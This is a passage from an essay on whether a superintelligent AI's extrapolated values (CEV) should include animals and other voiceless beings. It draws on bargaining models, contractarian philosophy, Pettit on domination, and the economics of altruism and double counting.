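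In 2023, after a criticism by Thomas Cederborg, Yudkowsky added a caveat about people who actively want harm. If the members of Bostrom's parliament fail to agree, each has a chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be a hundred times as bad as a heaven would be good. A 1 percent chance of hell is then so bad that the others would hand over all the resources to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use such a disagreement point. A procedure that rewards strong feelings can help people who would enjoy seeing a hen suffer as well as those who would hate it.

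Yudkowsky doesn't claim that care would always win, either. In the "selfish bastards" problem, he imagines that 90 percent of people, even after any reasonable extrapolation, would want to create artificial people and be free to hurt them. They would enjoy their power so much that the minority could not outbid them. As a possible safeguard, he suggests also extrapolating the wishes of the people who contributed to the AI project, and letting these approve or reject the result for all of humanity. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, this time discarding the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would care nothing for others' wishes or welfare. If the contributors' extrapolated wishes rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down.

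This could save the artificial people, whose fate the 90 percent would otherwise decide. But it works only if the contributors care about the artificial people, whose influence is therefore still indirect. It also goes well beyond the view that the bargainers' own care is enough, because it gives one group a veto in case everyone's combined care is too weak. Yudkowsky asks why the project should not first extrapolate animals' wishes too, subject to the same check. He again answers that animals aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry if it leaves them out.

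### Whom the builders have to agree with

Bradshaw's comment was part of a longer argument on LessWrong about whether power is the right test for inclusion. The argument began with Gordon Seidoh Worley's post *Moral Alignment* (2025), which discussed an idea he had heard from Ronen Bar, that developers should explicitly aim for AI that is good for all sentient beings, and not only for AI that shares human values. Worley had previously assumed that such AI would be good for animals too, because humans care about them. He now worried about an AI that served people well and ignored farmed animals, shrimp and insects, because many people don't seem to care much how these animals live.

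Bradshaw thought it not quite just that CEV would draw its values only from humans. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that people who say this seem to be confusing morality with game theory. He argued that the base consists of humans because they are the ones who must coordinate to get the AI built, not because of their moral status. He allowed that powerful AI systems might belong there too, if humans were cooperating with them. In his view, everyone would ideally like the AI to follow their own values alone, and anyone who cares about animals has that care among her values. He added that at least one of the people included will very likely think that animals matter, so animals will "get their share of the future" if the people in control want them to.

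Habryka's point about coordination explains why the hen has no seat, but it gives no reason to expect that she will be all right without one. His prediction that somebody will care about her does give such a reason, but one person can secure little for her. In the multiplicative model, a single bargainer with a care weight of 0.5 among a thousand selfish ones secures 0.05 percent for the hen.

Habryka could reasonably say that 0.05 percent of what a superintelligent AI might produce would be a fortune for every hen now alive. This may be the best reason to think a little care is enough, and it holds even if most people are indifferent. But it shows only that the people who care could afford to look after a great many hens. The owners of the other 99.95 percent could still breed more hens and cage them, unless the deal forbade it.

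Another commenter broadly agreed with Habryka's approach, but pointed out that a real bargain would drastically overrepresent powerful people, such as heads of state and the employees of AI companies. Habryka called this a hard bargaining problem and saw no way around it. He thought people could still converge on giving every living human an equal say, because it is the most natural Schelling point (an option people choose because each expects the others to find it obvious). The commenter was very sceptical, and knew of no bargain that had ended with equal weight for everyone in the world. They thought it far more likely that a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, would settle on an ad hoc division.

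Habryka gave several reasons for expecting something simpler. People would want to audit the instructions given to the AI, and simple principles are easier to audit. A very unequal division would make others race to build their own AI first, and he expected most such races to end with humanity losing the future altogether. He also said that one person, one vote is surprisingly close to how people already govern themselves. Another participant added that if vegans insisted on including animals, environmentalists on including trees, and ancestor worshippers on including their dead, nobody would agree on anything and the powerful would get their way.

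These are good reasons to want a simple rule, but they don't make one likely. Powerful people might reject equal weights and fail to agree on unequal ones, and then there would be no bargain to protect anybody. Participants also disputed the comparison with democracy. One noted that countries rarely hold referendums, and don't hold them on whether to fire nuclear weapons.

If powerful people care about hens as much as everyone else does, giving them extra weight doesn't change a hen's average share, but it does make that share less certain. Suppose that one person in ten has a care weight of 0.5 and the others have none. In the multiplicative model, a bargain among everyone gives the hen a share of 0.05. If five people chosen at random do the bargaining instead, there is a 59 percent chance that none of them cares about her, in which case she gets nothing. Otherwise she gets at least 0.1.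 Habryka's confidence that at least one person will speak up for animals is reasonable for a bargain among eight billion people, but much less so for a bargain among five.

Powerful people may care less about others than the average person does. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that people exaggerate this risk. It accepts that the leaders of autocracies are more likely than others to be evil, but argues that people are selected for such positions mostly for competence. It attributes much of the belief in Putin's depravity to social pressures that reinforce harsh judgements of political enemies, and to a habit of assuming that evil people are evil in every way. Even if that is right, a leader who is far from depraved can still be indifferent to hens.

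Bradshaw conceded the game theory but thought the moral question remained. If an AI carries out humanity's wishes and those wishes don't include giving other beings a say, it may be too late to change that. Habryka thought the question could wait until people were much wiser, and saw no reason to settle it irreversibly now. Someone else compared a base of humans without animals to a base of Americans without foreigners, in the hope that Americans would turn out to care about foreigners anyway. On Habryka's account, the cases differ because foreigners could obstruct an American project or start their own. But this also means that foreigners would never have to rely on Americans caring about them, whereas the hen can rely only on humans caring about it.

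### Contracts that protect those who cannot sign

Philosophers debated this question long before anyone applied it to AI. Contractarians hold that moral rules are the ones rational people would agree to for their own reasons. Critics object that such a contract leaves out animals and small children, who can't agree to anything. David Gauthier, one of the theory's leading defenders, conceded that it leaves out animals. Andrew I. Cohen argues in several papers that the theory leaves out fewer parties than critics claim, because contractors can care about others and bring that care to the agreement.

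In *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, Cohen (2008) draws on work by Christopher Morris to distinguish two ways of acquiring moral standing. Beings who can agree to restrain themselves in return for others' restraint have primary standing. Cohen sees little convincing evidence that any animal can do this. But the contractors can also agree to restrain themselves towards a being that offers nothing in return, which gives it secondary standing. Infants can get moral protection in the same way.

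Secondary standing protects the voiceless more than its name may suggest. Suppose A persuades B to accept a rule against caging hens. On Cohen's account, B then owes it to the hen herself, not just to A, to follow the rule, even though she influenced the bargain only through A. B can't excuse himself by saying that he never liked hens or that A has stopped paying attention. So the view that the bargainers' care is enough need not leave the voiceless dependent on continued kindness.

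Bargainers' care for animals protects them only if those bargainers have enough influence to get protection into the agreement. Cohen accepts that the animals' advocates may have too little influence to give the other contractors a reason to protect a given species. He suggests that people may owe no moral consideration directly to the Gila monster, a venomous lizard. If torturing one for fun is wrong, it would at most wrong other humans. The contractors might still forbid people to destroy Gila monsters gratuitously, because the lizards' saliva yields compounds for treating diabetes. That would protect the species for as long as it was useful, which is much less than what A wants for the hen.

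Cohen also expects the contract to favour humans and to discount the welfare of some or all animals. Its terms can change as the contractors and their circumstances change. They also depend on which coalitions form, and Morris considers the existing theory of coalitions too undeveloped to settle much. A later paper, *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (Cohen 2016), is more definite. It argues that contractarianism can give many animals enough standing to require "decent treatment", while allowing some beings to have more standing than others. However, what contractarianism can justify depends on what the contractors happen to care about. A group with no animal lovers could agree to a contract that did nothing for animals, and a contractarian would have no independent standard for calling it defective.

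John Rawls relied on the contractors' care for their descendants to protect people who don't yet exist. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined contractors choosing principles for their society without knowing what place they would have in it. They all belong to the same generation, though they don't know which one. Earlier generations have either saved something for them or not, and they can't change that. If they cared only about themselves, they would have no reason to save for later generations. Rawls therefore supposed that they were like heads of families, who want their nearest descendants to do well.

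This care needn't reach very far if each generation can make its own decisions. If each looks after its children and grandchildren, they can do the same for theirs, and the person born in 2150 benefits even though nobody alive today thinks about them. But if A and B fix an AI's aims permanently, their grandchildren can't renegotiate the deal on behalf of their own grandchildren. The person born in 2150, four or five generations away, would then depend on how much A and B care about people that distant.

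Rawls later gave up the assumption that the contractors care about their descendants. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), they have to choose a rule for saving that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Someone born in 2150 therefore benefits from the rule even if nobody who chose it cared about their descendants.

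## The view that protection by others' charity is insecure

Critics of relying on the bargainers' care want something like Rawls's later rule for the hen too. They can accept that A may turn out to be generous, but they object that the hen has no other protection if A isn't. Some add that depending on another's generosity is bad even while that generosity lasts.

### One person's wishes, or half of humanity's

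Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* considers two hypothetical proposals for whose extrapolated wishes a superintelligent AI should follow. CEO-CEV would include only the chief executive of the first company to build such an AI, and men-CEV would include only men. Either could turn out well, because after long reflection the executive might decide that everyone's interests matter as much as his own, and men might decide the same about women. Moret would still reject both if ordinary CEV were available, because the chance that reflection would not have this effect is too great, and the people left out would count only as far as those included cared about them.

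He then applies the same reasoning to ordinary CEV, which leaves out all nonhuman sentient beings. People might or might not come to care enough about hens and digital minds. The AI can't decide whose wishes to start from, since its designers have to choose that before it can work out what anyone wants. His alternative, Sentientist CEV, would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, adding new beings as they come into existence. If the AI instead counted everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and then serve them.

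Men-CEV is the better comparison because presumably many men would object to it even though they would be inside its base. Most people who dislike CEO-CEV would be outside its base, so they have a selfish reason to object. Men-CEV would seem worse if women were too weak to resist it. So even if Habryka said that the builders need women's cooperation and not hens', that couldn't be all that is wrong with men-CEV.

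Moret also argues that non-humans have more to fear from ordinary CEV than excluded people would have from the other two. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and other humans are closer and more similar than hens or computer programs. Humans have also kept farmed animals in factory farms and killed nearly all of them before adulthood. If men had treated women this way, we would expect men-CEV to go much worse for women than we do now. Defenders of CEV can answer that the people who did this had not reflected enough, but the record should still somewhat lower our confidence that ordinary CEV would go well for non-humans.

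Moret thinks excluded non-humans would be more likely than excluded humans to suffer on an enormous scale, even if people cared equally little about both. Digital minds may be much cheaper to copy than humans are to raise. A population of suffering wild animals can continue for a very long time without anyone maintaining it, while suffering humans would try to take control, improve their lives or stop having children. It is also harder to tell whether an insect or a program is suffering, so people could cause suffering without knowing it. He imagines settlers spreading wildlife to other planets because they enjoy nature, and an AI running detailed simulations of Earth's history, including its farms.

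His argument doesn't require these outcomes to be likely, because he thinks they would be bad enough to matter even at a low probability. But some of his own reservations concern outcomes that are just as bad and perhaps just as unlikely. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and then fail to detect their suffering. A programming error might also reverse the AI's goal, so that it did the opposite of what all sentient beings want. An AI pursuing a reversed version of ordinary CEV would be terrible for humans, but it would have less reason to torment hens, since most human wishes aren't about them.

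His other reservation is that pressing for a wider base could provoke a political backlash if some of the people making the decision strongly prefer a humans-only one, and this could leave animals worse off than ordinary CEV would have. Moret therefore claims only that there are very strong reasons for including all sentient beings if we could do it successfully, and leaves open whether anyone should try. This is a large concession, because including the hen would take a good deal of human goodwill, even though she would depend on it less afterwards.

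### Powerless people and powerless animals

On Arbital, Yudkowsky leaves animals out largely because they can't object. He would include babies, uncontacted tribes and frozen people whom future medicine might revive, though they can't object either. Moret thinks that if it would be unfair to leave these people out, it is also unfair to leave out other sentient beings who are just as powerless.

One of several reasons Yudkowsky gives for including powerless living people is that much of the appeal of CEV lies in not being a jerk, and ignoring them seems more jerkish than ignoring powerless dead people. This reason distinguishes the baby from the dead but not from the hen, which is also alive. Moret adds that people's sense of who it would be jerkish to exclude has changed a lot. An earlier society that chose the extrapolation base by this feeling would have left out many powerless humans.

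Another reason to include children and uncontacted tribes is that they will live in the future that the AI shapes, but so will a great many animals. The argument is, if anything, stronger for a person born in 2150, who will live entirely in that future but is excluded from a base of existing humans.

Yudkowsky also mentions that relatives might take offence. This distinguishes the four-year-old from the hen, but not from the dog, whose family might also take offence. It doesn't help an uncontacted tribe, because most of its members' relatives have never heard of AI either. And a child who gets a place because her parents would be angry depends on their power and love, which is the kind of dependence the critics dislike.

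His last reason is that including all living people keeps the boundary simple, and I think this one does separate humans from animals. If the builders could drop a tribe because it was powerless, anyone with only a little power would have to worry about being next. Excluding animals doesn't create that worry, because no human expects to be reclassified as a member of another species. "Every living human" is also much easier to define than "every sentient being". Moret answers that simplicity doesn't make a proposal morally better, since extrapolating one person would be simpler still. That is true, but Yudkowsky needs a boundary that many people will accept, and they would not accept extrapolating only one person.

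Simplicity explains why a coalition of humans would draw the line where Yudkowsky does, but not why the tribe is owed a place and the hen isn't. There are large differences between a baby and a hen. The baby will grow up and may then resent what others decided for her, though this isn't true of everyone with a severe lifelong disability. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2006), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, describes another difference by comparing a child with a mental disability to a chimpanzee with some similar abilities. The chimpanzee may be living a good chimpanzee life, while the disability cuts the child off from things she might otherwise have had. The child therefore has a claim to special help in taking part in human society, and the chimpanzee has no comparable claim to language lessons. But this difference concerns what each needs, and in Nussbaum's view both have claims.

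Yudkowsky also worried that animals' extrapolated wishes would be strange, and this might still be a reason to keep animals out of the base. Moret is less worried, because the base would include the predators' wish to hunt but also their victims' wish not to suffer.

### Living at someone's discretion

Even if everyone knew that the chief executive was kind and that CEO-CEV would give them all long and comfortable lives, many people would still object to living at one person's discretion. The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) starts from Isaiah Berlin's picture of a free choice as one where all the doors are open, including the ones you don't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them, because if there is one, you go where you like only with the doorkeeper's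 permission.

Pettit calls this power domination, and people can have it without using it. His examples include a slave with a kindly master and an employee whose boss can fire her at will. Each can do as she likes only while the other person's goodwill lasts. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes the Roman view that a slave was completely unfree however much latitude the master allowed.

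The dog in B's family is in a similar position. It eats well and gets long walks, but all of this would end if the family lost interest. Pettit's theory doesn't quite fit the dog, though. He thinks it makes sense to ask whether someone else controls your choice only if you could otherwise make that choice yourself, and he says a free society must secure the freedom of "at least its adult, able-minded, relatively permanent residents". The older idea of domination is wider. In *Just freedom*, an interview with Prospect, Pettit says the Romans used *dominatio* for what women, children and slaves suffered under a master.

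Someone has to have power over a four-year-old, but it matters whether anybody can check that power. A court can remove a child from violent parents without their permission. In a bargain where only A cares about the hen, nobody can overrule A if she decides to give the hen up for something else.

If the bargainers can revise the deal, the hen needs A's goodwill for as long as the AI runs. Locking the deal would protect her if A stops caring about her, but her safety would then depend on the original terms, and anything A forgot to ask for could not be added later.

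Everyone depends to some extent on others' goodwill. A constitution protects people only while enough of them are willing to uphold it. Unlike the hen, though, citizens can at least vote and protest. Giving her a term in the formula would make her independent of A's affection, but she would still depend on whoever chose the term and whoever measured her welfare.

I doubt that domination is a separate harm to the hen. If she lives well until she dies, it is hard to say what she has lost merely because A could have treated her badly. The complaint is much more convincing for the person born in 2150, who will live as an adult under aims that strangers chose and may reasonably resent that even if the strangers were kind. Philosophers also disagree about Pettit's theory. Pettit notes that Niko Kolodny has challenged the role it gives to non-domination in deciding what the state should do.

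### Charity and entitlement

Nussbaum (2003) makes a different moral complaint in *Beyond the Social Contract*, which criticises theories that derive justice from an agreement for mutual advantage between people of roughly equal power. Her complaint doesn't depend on the hen's freedom or on whether the hen would mind. Rawls has his contractors assume that everyone can cooperate fully over a complete life. He leaves provision for severe disabilities to legislation after the contractors have chosen the basic principles.

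Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, is one of the people this affects. She loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read. Legislators may well provide for her, but Nussbaum objects that they would do so "out of charity", even though Sesha has a claim to support as a matter of basic justice. Gauthier says more bluntly than Rawls that people like Sesha aren't party to the moral relationships his theory supports.

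Rawls places animals outside the theory of justice too, though he thinks we owe them compassion. Nussbaum replies that contract theories conflate who frames the principles with whom the principles are for. A hen can't help frame principles, but that doesn't mean they shouldn't be for her. Humans also have little to gain from bargaining with animals, since they can kill the ones that bother them. When Nussbaum calls cruelty to a hen unjust, she is saying that the hen has a right not to suffer it and that the person who hurts the hen wrongs her.

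Compassion can also be fickle. In 55 BC, the Roman leader Pompey staged a fight between men and elephants, and the trapped elephants seemed to beg the crowd for pity. The crowd rose and cursed Pompey. Nussbaum tells this story but warns that sympathy is easily corrupted when people's comforts depend on using animals. She also describes a 2000 ruling by the High Court of Kerala, in India, that circus animals were "beings entitled to dignified existence". A ruling like that can still be cited when the public feels no sympathy for the animals.

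Even people who reliably care about others may not give them what they need. *Disability and the Social Contract*, Silvers and Stein's review of Nussbaum's later book on the subject, points out that productive people have reasons to provide for the disabled, since they would otherwise worry about their own relatives and friends. But they would design the help from their own point of view rather than the recipients'. In the same way, A might spend the hen's share on a pretty meadow because she likes to picture hens in meadows, when the hen would do better with more shelter.

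The philosopher Thomas Scanlon suggests two replies that contractarians could make. The contractors could act as trustees for those who can't take part, or the contract could cover only part of morality. Nussbaum rejects the first idea for a contract like Rawls's, because people like Sesha would still be included only because some contractor cared about them. She prefers the second, but thinks that a theory of society's basic institutions can't leave so much for later. Her objection seems even stronger for an AI, because if a bargain settles everything a superintelligence will do, there may be no later stage at which to add what the bargain left out.

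Another reply, from Cohen, is that once A and B have agreed not to cage hens, B owes this to the hen herself. This answers much of the complaint about charity, but only for beings the contractors have already decided to protect. Silvers and Stein also cite Silvers's work with Leslie Francis on contracts based on trust, which emphasize vulnerability and dependence. Such contracts might include Sesha, who has close relationships with the people around her, but it is harder to see how they would include someone nobody alive will ever meet.

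A contractarian can also point out that Nussbaum relies on care herself. She avoids the problem she finds in Rawls by supposing that people count the good of vulnerable others as part of their own, as A does when she cares about the hen. I think this is right about the hen's prospects, since an entitlement doesn't protect her until somebody acts on it. But the entitlement does affect who should provide the hen's share. If the share is charity, A can reasonably be expected to provide it, since she is the one who wants it. If A and B both owe it to the hen, B should provide half even though he doesn't care about her.

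### Threatening the hen to get at A

B may also be able to use A's care against her. In the additive model with a selfish B and $a=0.5$, a unit for the hen is worth half a unit to A. Without threats, A and B take half each and the hen gets nothing.

Now suppose B announces that if talks fail, he will do the hen harm equivalent to losing 0.4 of a unit. A's utility at the disagreement point falls from 0 to $-0.5\times 0.4=-0.2$, while B's stays at 0. The product of their gains becomes

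$$(x_A+0.2)(1-x_A),$$

which is largest when $x_A=0.4$. B gets the other 0.6. He has taken a tenth of the whole unit from A by threatening an animal he has nothing against, and the threat would have been useless if A hadn't cared.

| A's care weight | Without the threat: A, B, hen | With the threat: A, B, hen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| 1.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.7, 0.3 |

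In the last row, A is so devoted to the hen that she gives it everything she wins. She keeps nothing for herself, so the threat lowers only the hen's share, from 0.5 to 0.3. The multiplicative model can't represent threats like this, because its shares never go below zero and A's utility is already zero if talks fail.

B's threat works because it would hurt A more than it would hurt him. If carrying it out lowered his fallback by 0.2, as much as it lowers A's, they would be back to half each. The same would happen if he cared about the hen as much as A does. Threats against the hen therefore favour whichever bargainer cares about her less. B also has to convince A that he would carry out the threat, although he would gain nothing by hurting the hen once talks had failed.

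A's simplest defence is to pretend not to care about the hen. An AI that read people's wishes directly from their minds would remove this defence and show B exactly how much he could extract by threatening the hen.

The obvious remedy is a rule that leaves threats out of the disagreement point. A's fallback would then be what would happen if B pursued his own aims without trying to influence her. In the example, B has no reason to hurt the hen except to influence A, so A's fallback returns to 0 and A's share to 0.5. With the devoted A, the hen also gets her 0.5 back.

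But the rule covers only harm that B would do in order to influence A. Suppose B owns an egg farm that does the hen the same 0.4 of harm, and the deal would close it. If talks failed, he would keep the farm running for the eggs, so this isn't a threat and the rule doesn't exclude it. A gets at most 0.4, and less if the farm is profitable, because the profit improves B's fallback. A bargainer who expected the negotiations could even build a farm beforehand. The rule also wouldn't exclude harm by the people in Yudkowsky's caveat on Arbital, who sincerely want others to suffer.

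A stricter rule would calculate A's fallback as if the hen would come to no harm, whatever B's reasons for harming her. This would also cover the farm. However, the fallback would no longer match what would really happen if talks failed, and B could refuse to bargain under the rule, since the deal needs his consent. An AI can follow a formula that ignores threats, but the people choosing the formula can still threaten one another while they choose it. They would probably agree on the stricter rule most easily before anyone knew who would own the farms.

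## Trustees for the voiceless and the problem of counting them twice

A rule that leaves out threats stops B from using the hen against A, but she still gets only what A and B want for her. A trustee could get her more by giving her welfare direct weight, which it would keep even if A stopped caring about her. But while A cares, the hen's welfare enters the calculation twice, once through the trustee and again through A's utility. Economists call this double counting, and they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

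### The case for direct weight

Carlier and Treich (2020), in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics*, imagine that a super-intelligent species invades Earth. The aliens' economists have sophisticated theories of fairness that cover only aliens. The aliens like to eat humans but care somewhat about human welfare, so they keep some of their humans free-range and pay more for the meat. This concern gives the humans indirect weight. If the aliens grew fonder of them, the humans would get more space, but the economists would still measure only how much human suffering bothered aliens.

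Carlier and Treich think economists treat animals in much the same way. When a study values a hen's welfare at all, it usually does so by what people would pay to improve it. Even in thought experiments like Rawls's, people imagine that they might turn out to be poor, disabled or enslaved, but rarely that they might be an animal. Carlier and Treich want economists to value animals' welfare directly, at least sometimes. The few models that do so assume a planner "who acts on behalf of animals", which amounts to a trustee.

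Their main reason is moral. Pain matters to the animal that feels it, whether or not a person minds. But willingness to pay is also a poor measure of how animals fare. The economist Nicolas Treich has since written an introduction to the field, *Animal Economics* (Treich, 2025). In a talk with the same title, Treich cites a study in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. If a bargainer's care works like this, it gives the additional 198,000 birds almost no weight.

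Direct weight can change the verdict on a policy. Treich's example is Project Isabela, which killed at least 140,000 goats, 18,000 pigs and 1,000 donkeys in the Galápagos to restore the habitat of giant tortoises. Many people consider it one of the most successful programmes of its kind. It cost $10.5 million, but Treich values the animals' lost years of life at more than €2.7 billion. That figure assumes that the goats would otherwise have had perfectly good lives, and it leaves out whatever the tortoises gained. Even so, a trustee for the goats would at least have made someone estimate the loss.

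The talk also gives a formula for social welfare that counts animals both directly and through people. With $w_s$ for the moral weight of a species, it is

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{N_h} g_h(u_{hi})+\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s} w_s\,\beta_{sj}\,g_s(u_{sj}).$$

The first sum runs over the $N_h$ humans, and $u_{hi}$ is the utility of human $i$. The second runs over the $S$ species and the $N_s$ animals in each, and $u_{sj}$ is the utility of animal $j$ in species $s$. The term $\beta_{sj}$ adjusts the weight of an individual animal. The functions $g_h$ and $g_s$ allow the formula to do more than add up utilities, for instance by giving priority to those who are worse off. A human's utility is

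$$u_{hi}=m_{hi}+\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\alpha_{isj}\,u_{sj},$$

where $m_{hi}$ is what she gets from her own material circumstances and $\alpha_{isj}$ is how much she cares about that particular animal.

Suppose we just add up utilities, so that $g_h$ and $g_s$ change nothing. One animal's utility then has a total weight of

$$w_s\beta_{sj}+\sum_{i=1}^{N_h}\alpha_{isj}.$$

The first term is its direct weight and the second is its indirect weight, which grows with the number of people who care. Carlier and Treich report an estimate, based on neuron counts, that a year of human life is worth about 344 years of a mammal's life. That would give a pig a direct weight of about 0.003. If a thousand people each cared about one famous pig at a rate of 0.003, its indirect weight would be 3. Its welfare would then count for about three times as much as a person's own material welfare, almost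 entirely because those people care about it.

Treich's formula also resembles a bargain if $g_h$ and $g_s$ are logarithms, because maximising $W$ is then the same as maximising a product of utilities. This is the Nash product for a bargain in which everyone's fallback is zero and each animal has a trustee, whose factor in the product has the exponent $w_s\beta_{sj}$.

### What a trustee adds to care

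In the three-party model, let the trustee's utility be C's share, and give the trustee's factor an exponent of $w$. The product becomes

$$x_A^{1-a}\,x_B^{1-b}\,x_C^{a+b+w}.$$

The shares are still in proportion to the exponents, which now add up to $2+w$, so C gets

$$x_C=\frac{a+b+w}{2+w}.$$

When A and B each give C a care weight of 0.2, C gets 0.2 without a trustee. Adding a trustee with as much weight as a bargainer ($w=1$) gives C 0.333 if the formula ignores A's and B's care. If the formula also counts their care, C gets 0.467, while A and B get 0.267 each.

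This is more than A and B want for C, even though they care about her. Judged by their own caring utilities, A and B would each be better off if the formula left out their care, with a utility of 0.333 instead of 0.298. A's pleasure in C's share counts towards A's gain, so the formula leaves A less for herself, although the trustee has already secured more for C than A would have given her. If A and B could hide their feelings, each would do best to claim not to care at all, and C would get 0.333 instead of the 0.467 she would get from an AI that read their minds.

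One remedy is to choose the trustee's weight with the existing care in mind. Suppose the aim is for C to have a share $T$. Setting $x_C=T$ gives $T(2+w)=a+b+w$, and solving for $w$ gives

$$w=\frac{2T-a-b}{1-T}.$$

If the target for C is one third and A and B each give her a care weight of 0.2, the trustee needs a weight $w$ of 0.4. A, B and C then get a third each. If A and B didn't care about C, the trustee would need the full weight of 1. If their care already gave C more than the target, the formula would make $w$ negative and the trustee would work against her, so a sensible rule would not let $w$ go below zero.

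This remedy has problems. If the trustee's weight falls when bargainers report caring about C, A can gain at B's expense by hiding her care. The trustee's weight then rises from 0.4 to 0.7, which keeps C's share at a third, but A's share rises to 0.370 and B's falls to 0.296. If the weight is instead fixed at 0.4 and both bargainers later stop caring, C's share falls to 0.167. The necessary weight also grows with the number of bargainers. If a thousand bargainers each have a care weight of 0.2, a trustee with the weight of one bargainer raises C's share only from 0.2 to 0.2008. Raising it to a third would take a trustee weight of 200.

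How much a trustee adds depends on what the bargainers want for C. Suppose A regards any deal that gives C less than 0.2 as no better than no deal, but doesn't care how much more than that she gets. B is selfish. Without a trustee, C gets exactly 0.2. With a trustee of weight 1, the three split equally, which meets A's condition. C gets 0.333, no more than the trustee would win for her alone, so there is no double counting. A trustee with a weight of 0.4 would win her only 0.167 alone, but A's condition would raise her share to 0.2.

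The double counting is worse with the additive utilities than in the original model. Weights of 0.2 are too low to get C anything without a trustee, but they make A and B much easier for a trustee to bargain with. Each unit that moves from A to C lowers A's utility by only 0.8 and raises B's by 0.2.

| What A and B want | C's share from care alone | From a trustee alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
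| Both care at 0.2, multiplicative | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.467 |
| Both care at 0.2, additive | 0 | 0.333 | 0.556 |
| A wants C to have at least 0.2, B is selfish | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Treich's formula gives the additive case for two people and one hen, if we use logarithms and give the hen a weight of 1. Someone designing a bargain would therefore need to know both how much people care and whether they would be satisfied once the hen had enough.

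### Hens, rent and compensation

Economists usually discuss double counting in connection with cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what a policy is worth to everyone and compares the total with its cost. In *Animal Welfare Economics*, Lusk and Norwood (2011) apply cost-benefit analysis to California's vote to outlaw caged eggs. They first ask what readers would think of an analysis that counted the benefits to men but not to women. Most people would reject it, yet analysts routinely count only the benefits to humans.

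They then count the hens, using made-up numbers. Suppose the ban is worth $100 million a year to the hens and costs Californians $75 million, and Californians as a group gain 25 cents for every dollar the hens gain. Californians then get $25 million of pleasure from the hens' improvement, which is less than the ban costs them. Including the hens' own $100 million raises the total benefit to $125 million, which exceeds the cost, so the ban passes.

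Economists often also ask whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Hens could in effect do this if a farmer gave them more space but cheaper feed. Lusk and Norwood conclude that no transfer could leave both hens and people better off, because people become sadder as the hens give up their gains. But their calculation omits the $25 million of pleasure that people had from the ban before any transfer. Suppose the hens give people $99 million of their $100 million gain. The hens keep $1 million, which is worth $0.25 million to the people who care about them. After paying the $75 million, people are $24.25 million better off.

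The problem does arise if the ban costs more. At $110 million, the ban still passes the test that counts both the hens' gain and people's altruism, because the benefits total $125 million. But even if the hens gave up their entire gain to compensate people, people would be $10 million short, because the altruistic benefit shrinks as the hens give up their gain and disappears when none is left. Compensation can therefore work only if the hens' own gain exceeds the cost. Lusk and Norwood state much the same condition elsewhere in the article, and their $75 million ban meets it.

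Their practical advice still holds after the correction. Analysts can count either the animals or people's altruism, but they shouldn't count both. Under that rule, C could have 0.333 or 0.2 in the three-party model, but not 0.467.

The general result behind this advice comes from the economist Theodore Bergstrom. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) introduces it with two friends, Alice and Bob, who could rent a larger apartment, with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob, for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 for their own room and another $50 for the other's. This totals $300, so the apartment looks worth renting. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Each is $25 worse off and also sorry about the other's loss.

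The mistake was to count Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but not her regret about Bob's rent. If we leave out both, the apartment is worth $200, which is the most rent they should pay. We would also get the right answer by asking each of them what they would pay if the other had to pay the same, because they would then consider the other's rent as well as the other's room.

Bergstrom shows that this holds more widely when altruism is "pure", meaning that people want for others what those others want for themselves. If the sum of everyone's private values exceeds a project's cost, the cost can be shared in a way that leaves everyone better off. The reverse doesn't always hold, because people may accept a loss for the sake of someone they love. But if moving money around couldn't by itself make everyone better off, then under fairly weak technical assumptions, expanding a public project can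 benefit everyone only if the sum of marginal private values is at least the marginal cost. The economist Paul Milgrom likewise held that the right measure of benefits is the sum of private values. Another economist, Michael Hanemann, replied that altruistic values are as legitimate as any others.

How this dispute is resolved makes a large difference. Bergstrom cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

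A bargain over an AI should still count the bargainers' care for the hen when she has no trustee. If we drop the $50 that Bob would pay for Alice's study, Alice's own $100 is still in the sum. But suppose the study were instead a sunny room for a cat, which can't pay rent. Bob's $50 would then be the only amount in the sum, and dropping it would value the cat's comfort at nothing. Similarly, if we drop A's and B's care, C gets 0.333 when she has a trustee and zero when she has none.

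Bergstrom's discussion of wildlife fits this reading. Surveys ask what households would pay to increase the population of whooping cranes, which most of them will never see. He doesn't propose discarding the answers, but he thinks the right figure is the largest tax increase people would accept for themselves and others like them. The cranes have no valuation of their own in the sum, so if people's concern for them were left out, nothing would replace it. Leaving care for others out of a bargain is therefore much safer once the beneficiary has a trustee.

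### Several people who love the same child

The same interest can also count more than once without a trustee. Suppose two parents could buy something that would benefit their child by 10 and cost each parent 6. Each parent values the child's gain 0.7 times as much as an equal gain of their own, and they don't care about each other. Each therefore counts a gain of 7 against a loss of 6, so both agree to buy it. But the child gains only 10 while the parents lose 12 between them, so the family's total falls by 2.

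Each parent has counted the child's whole gain but only half of the cost, and so comes out only 1 ahead. If they cared about each other even a little, they would refuse, because giving the other's loss of 6 a weight of more than a sixth would outweigh that 1.

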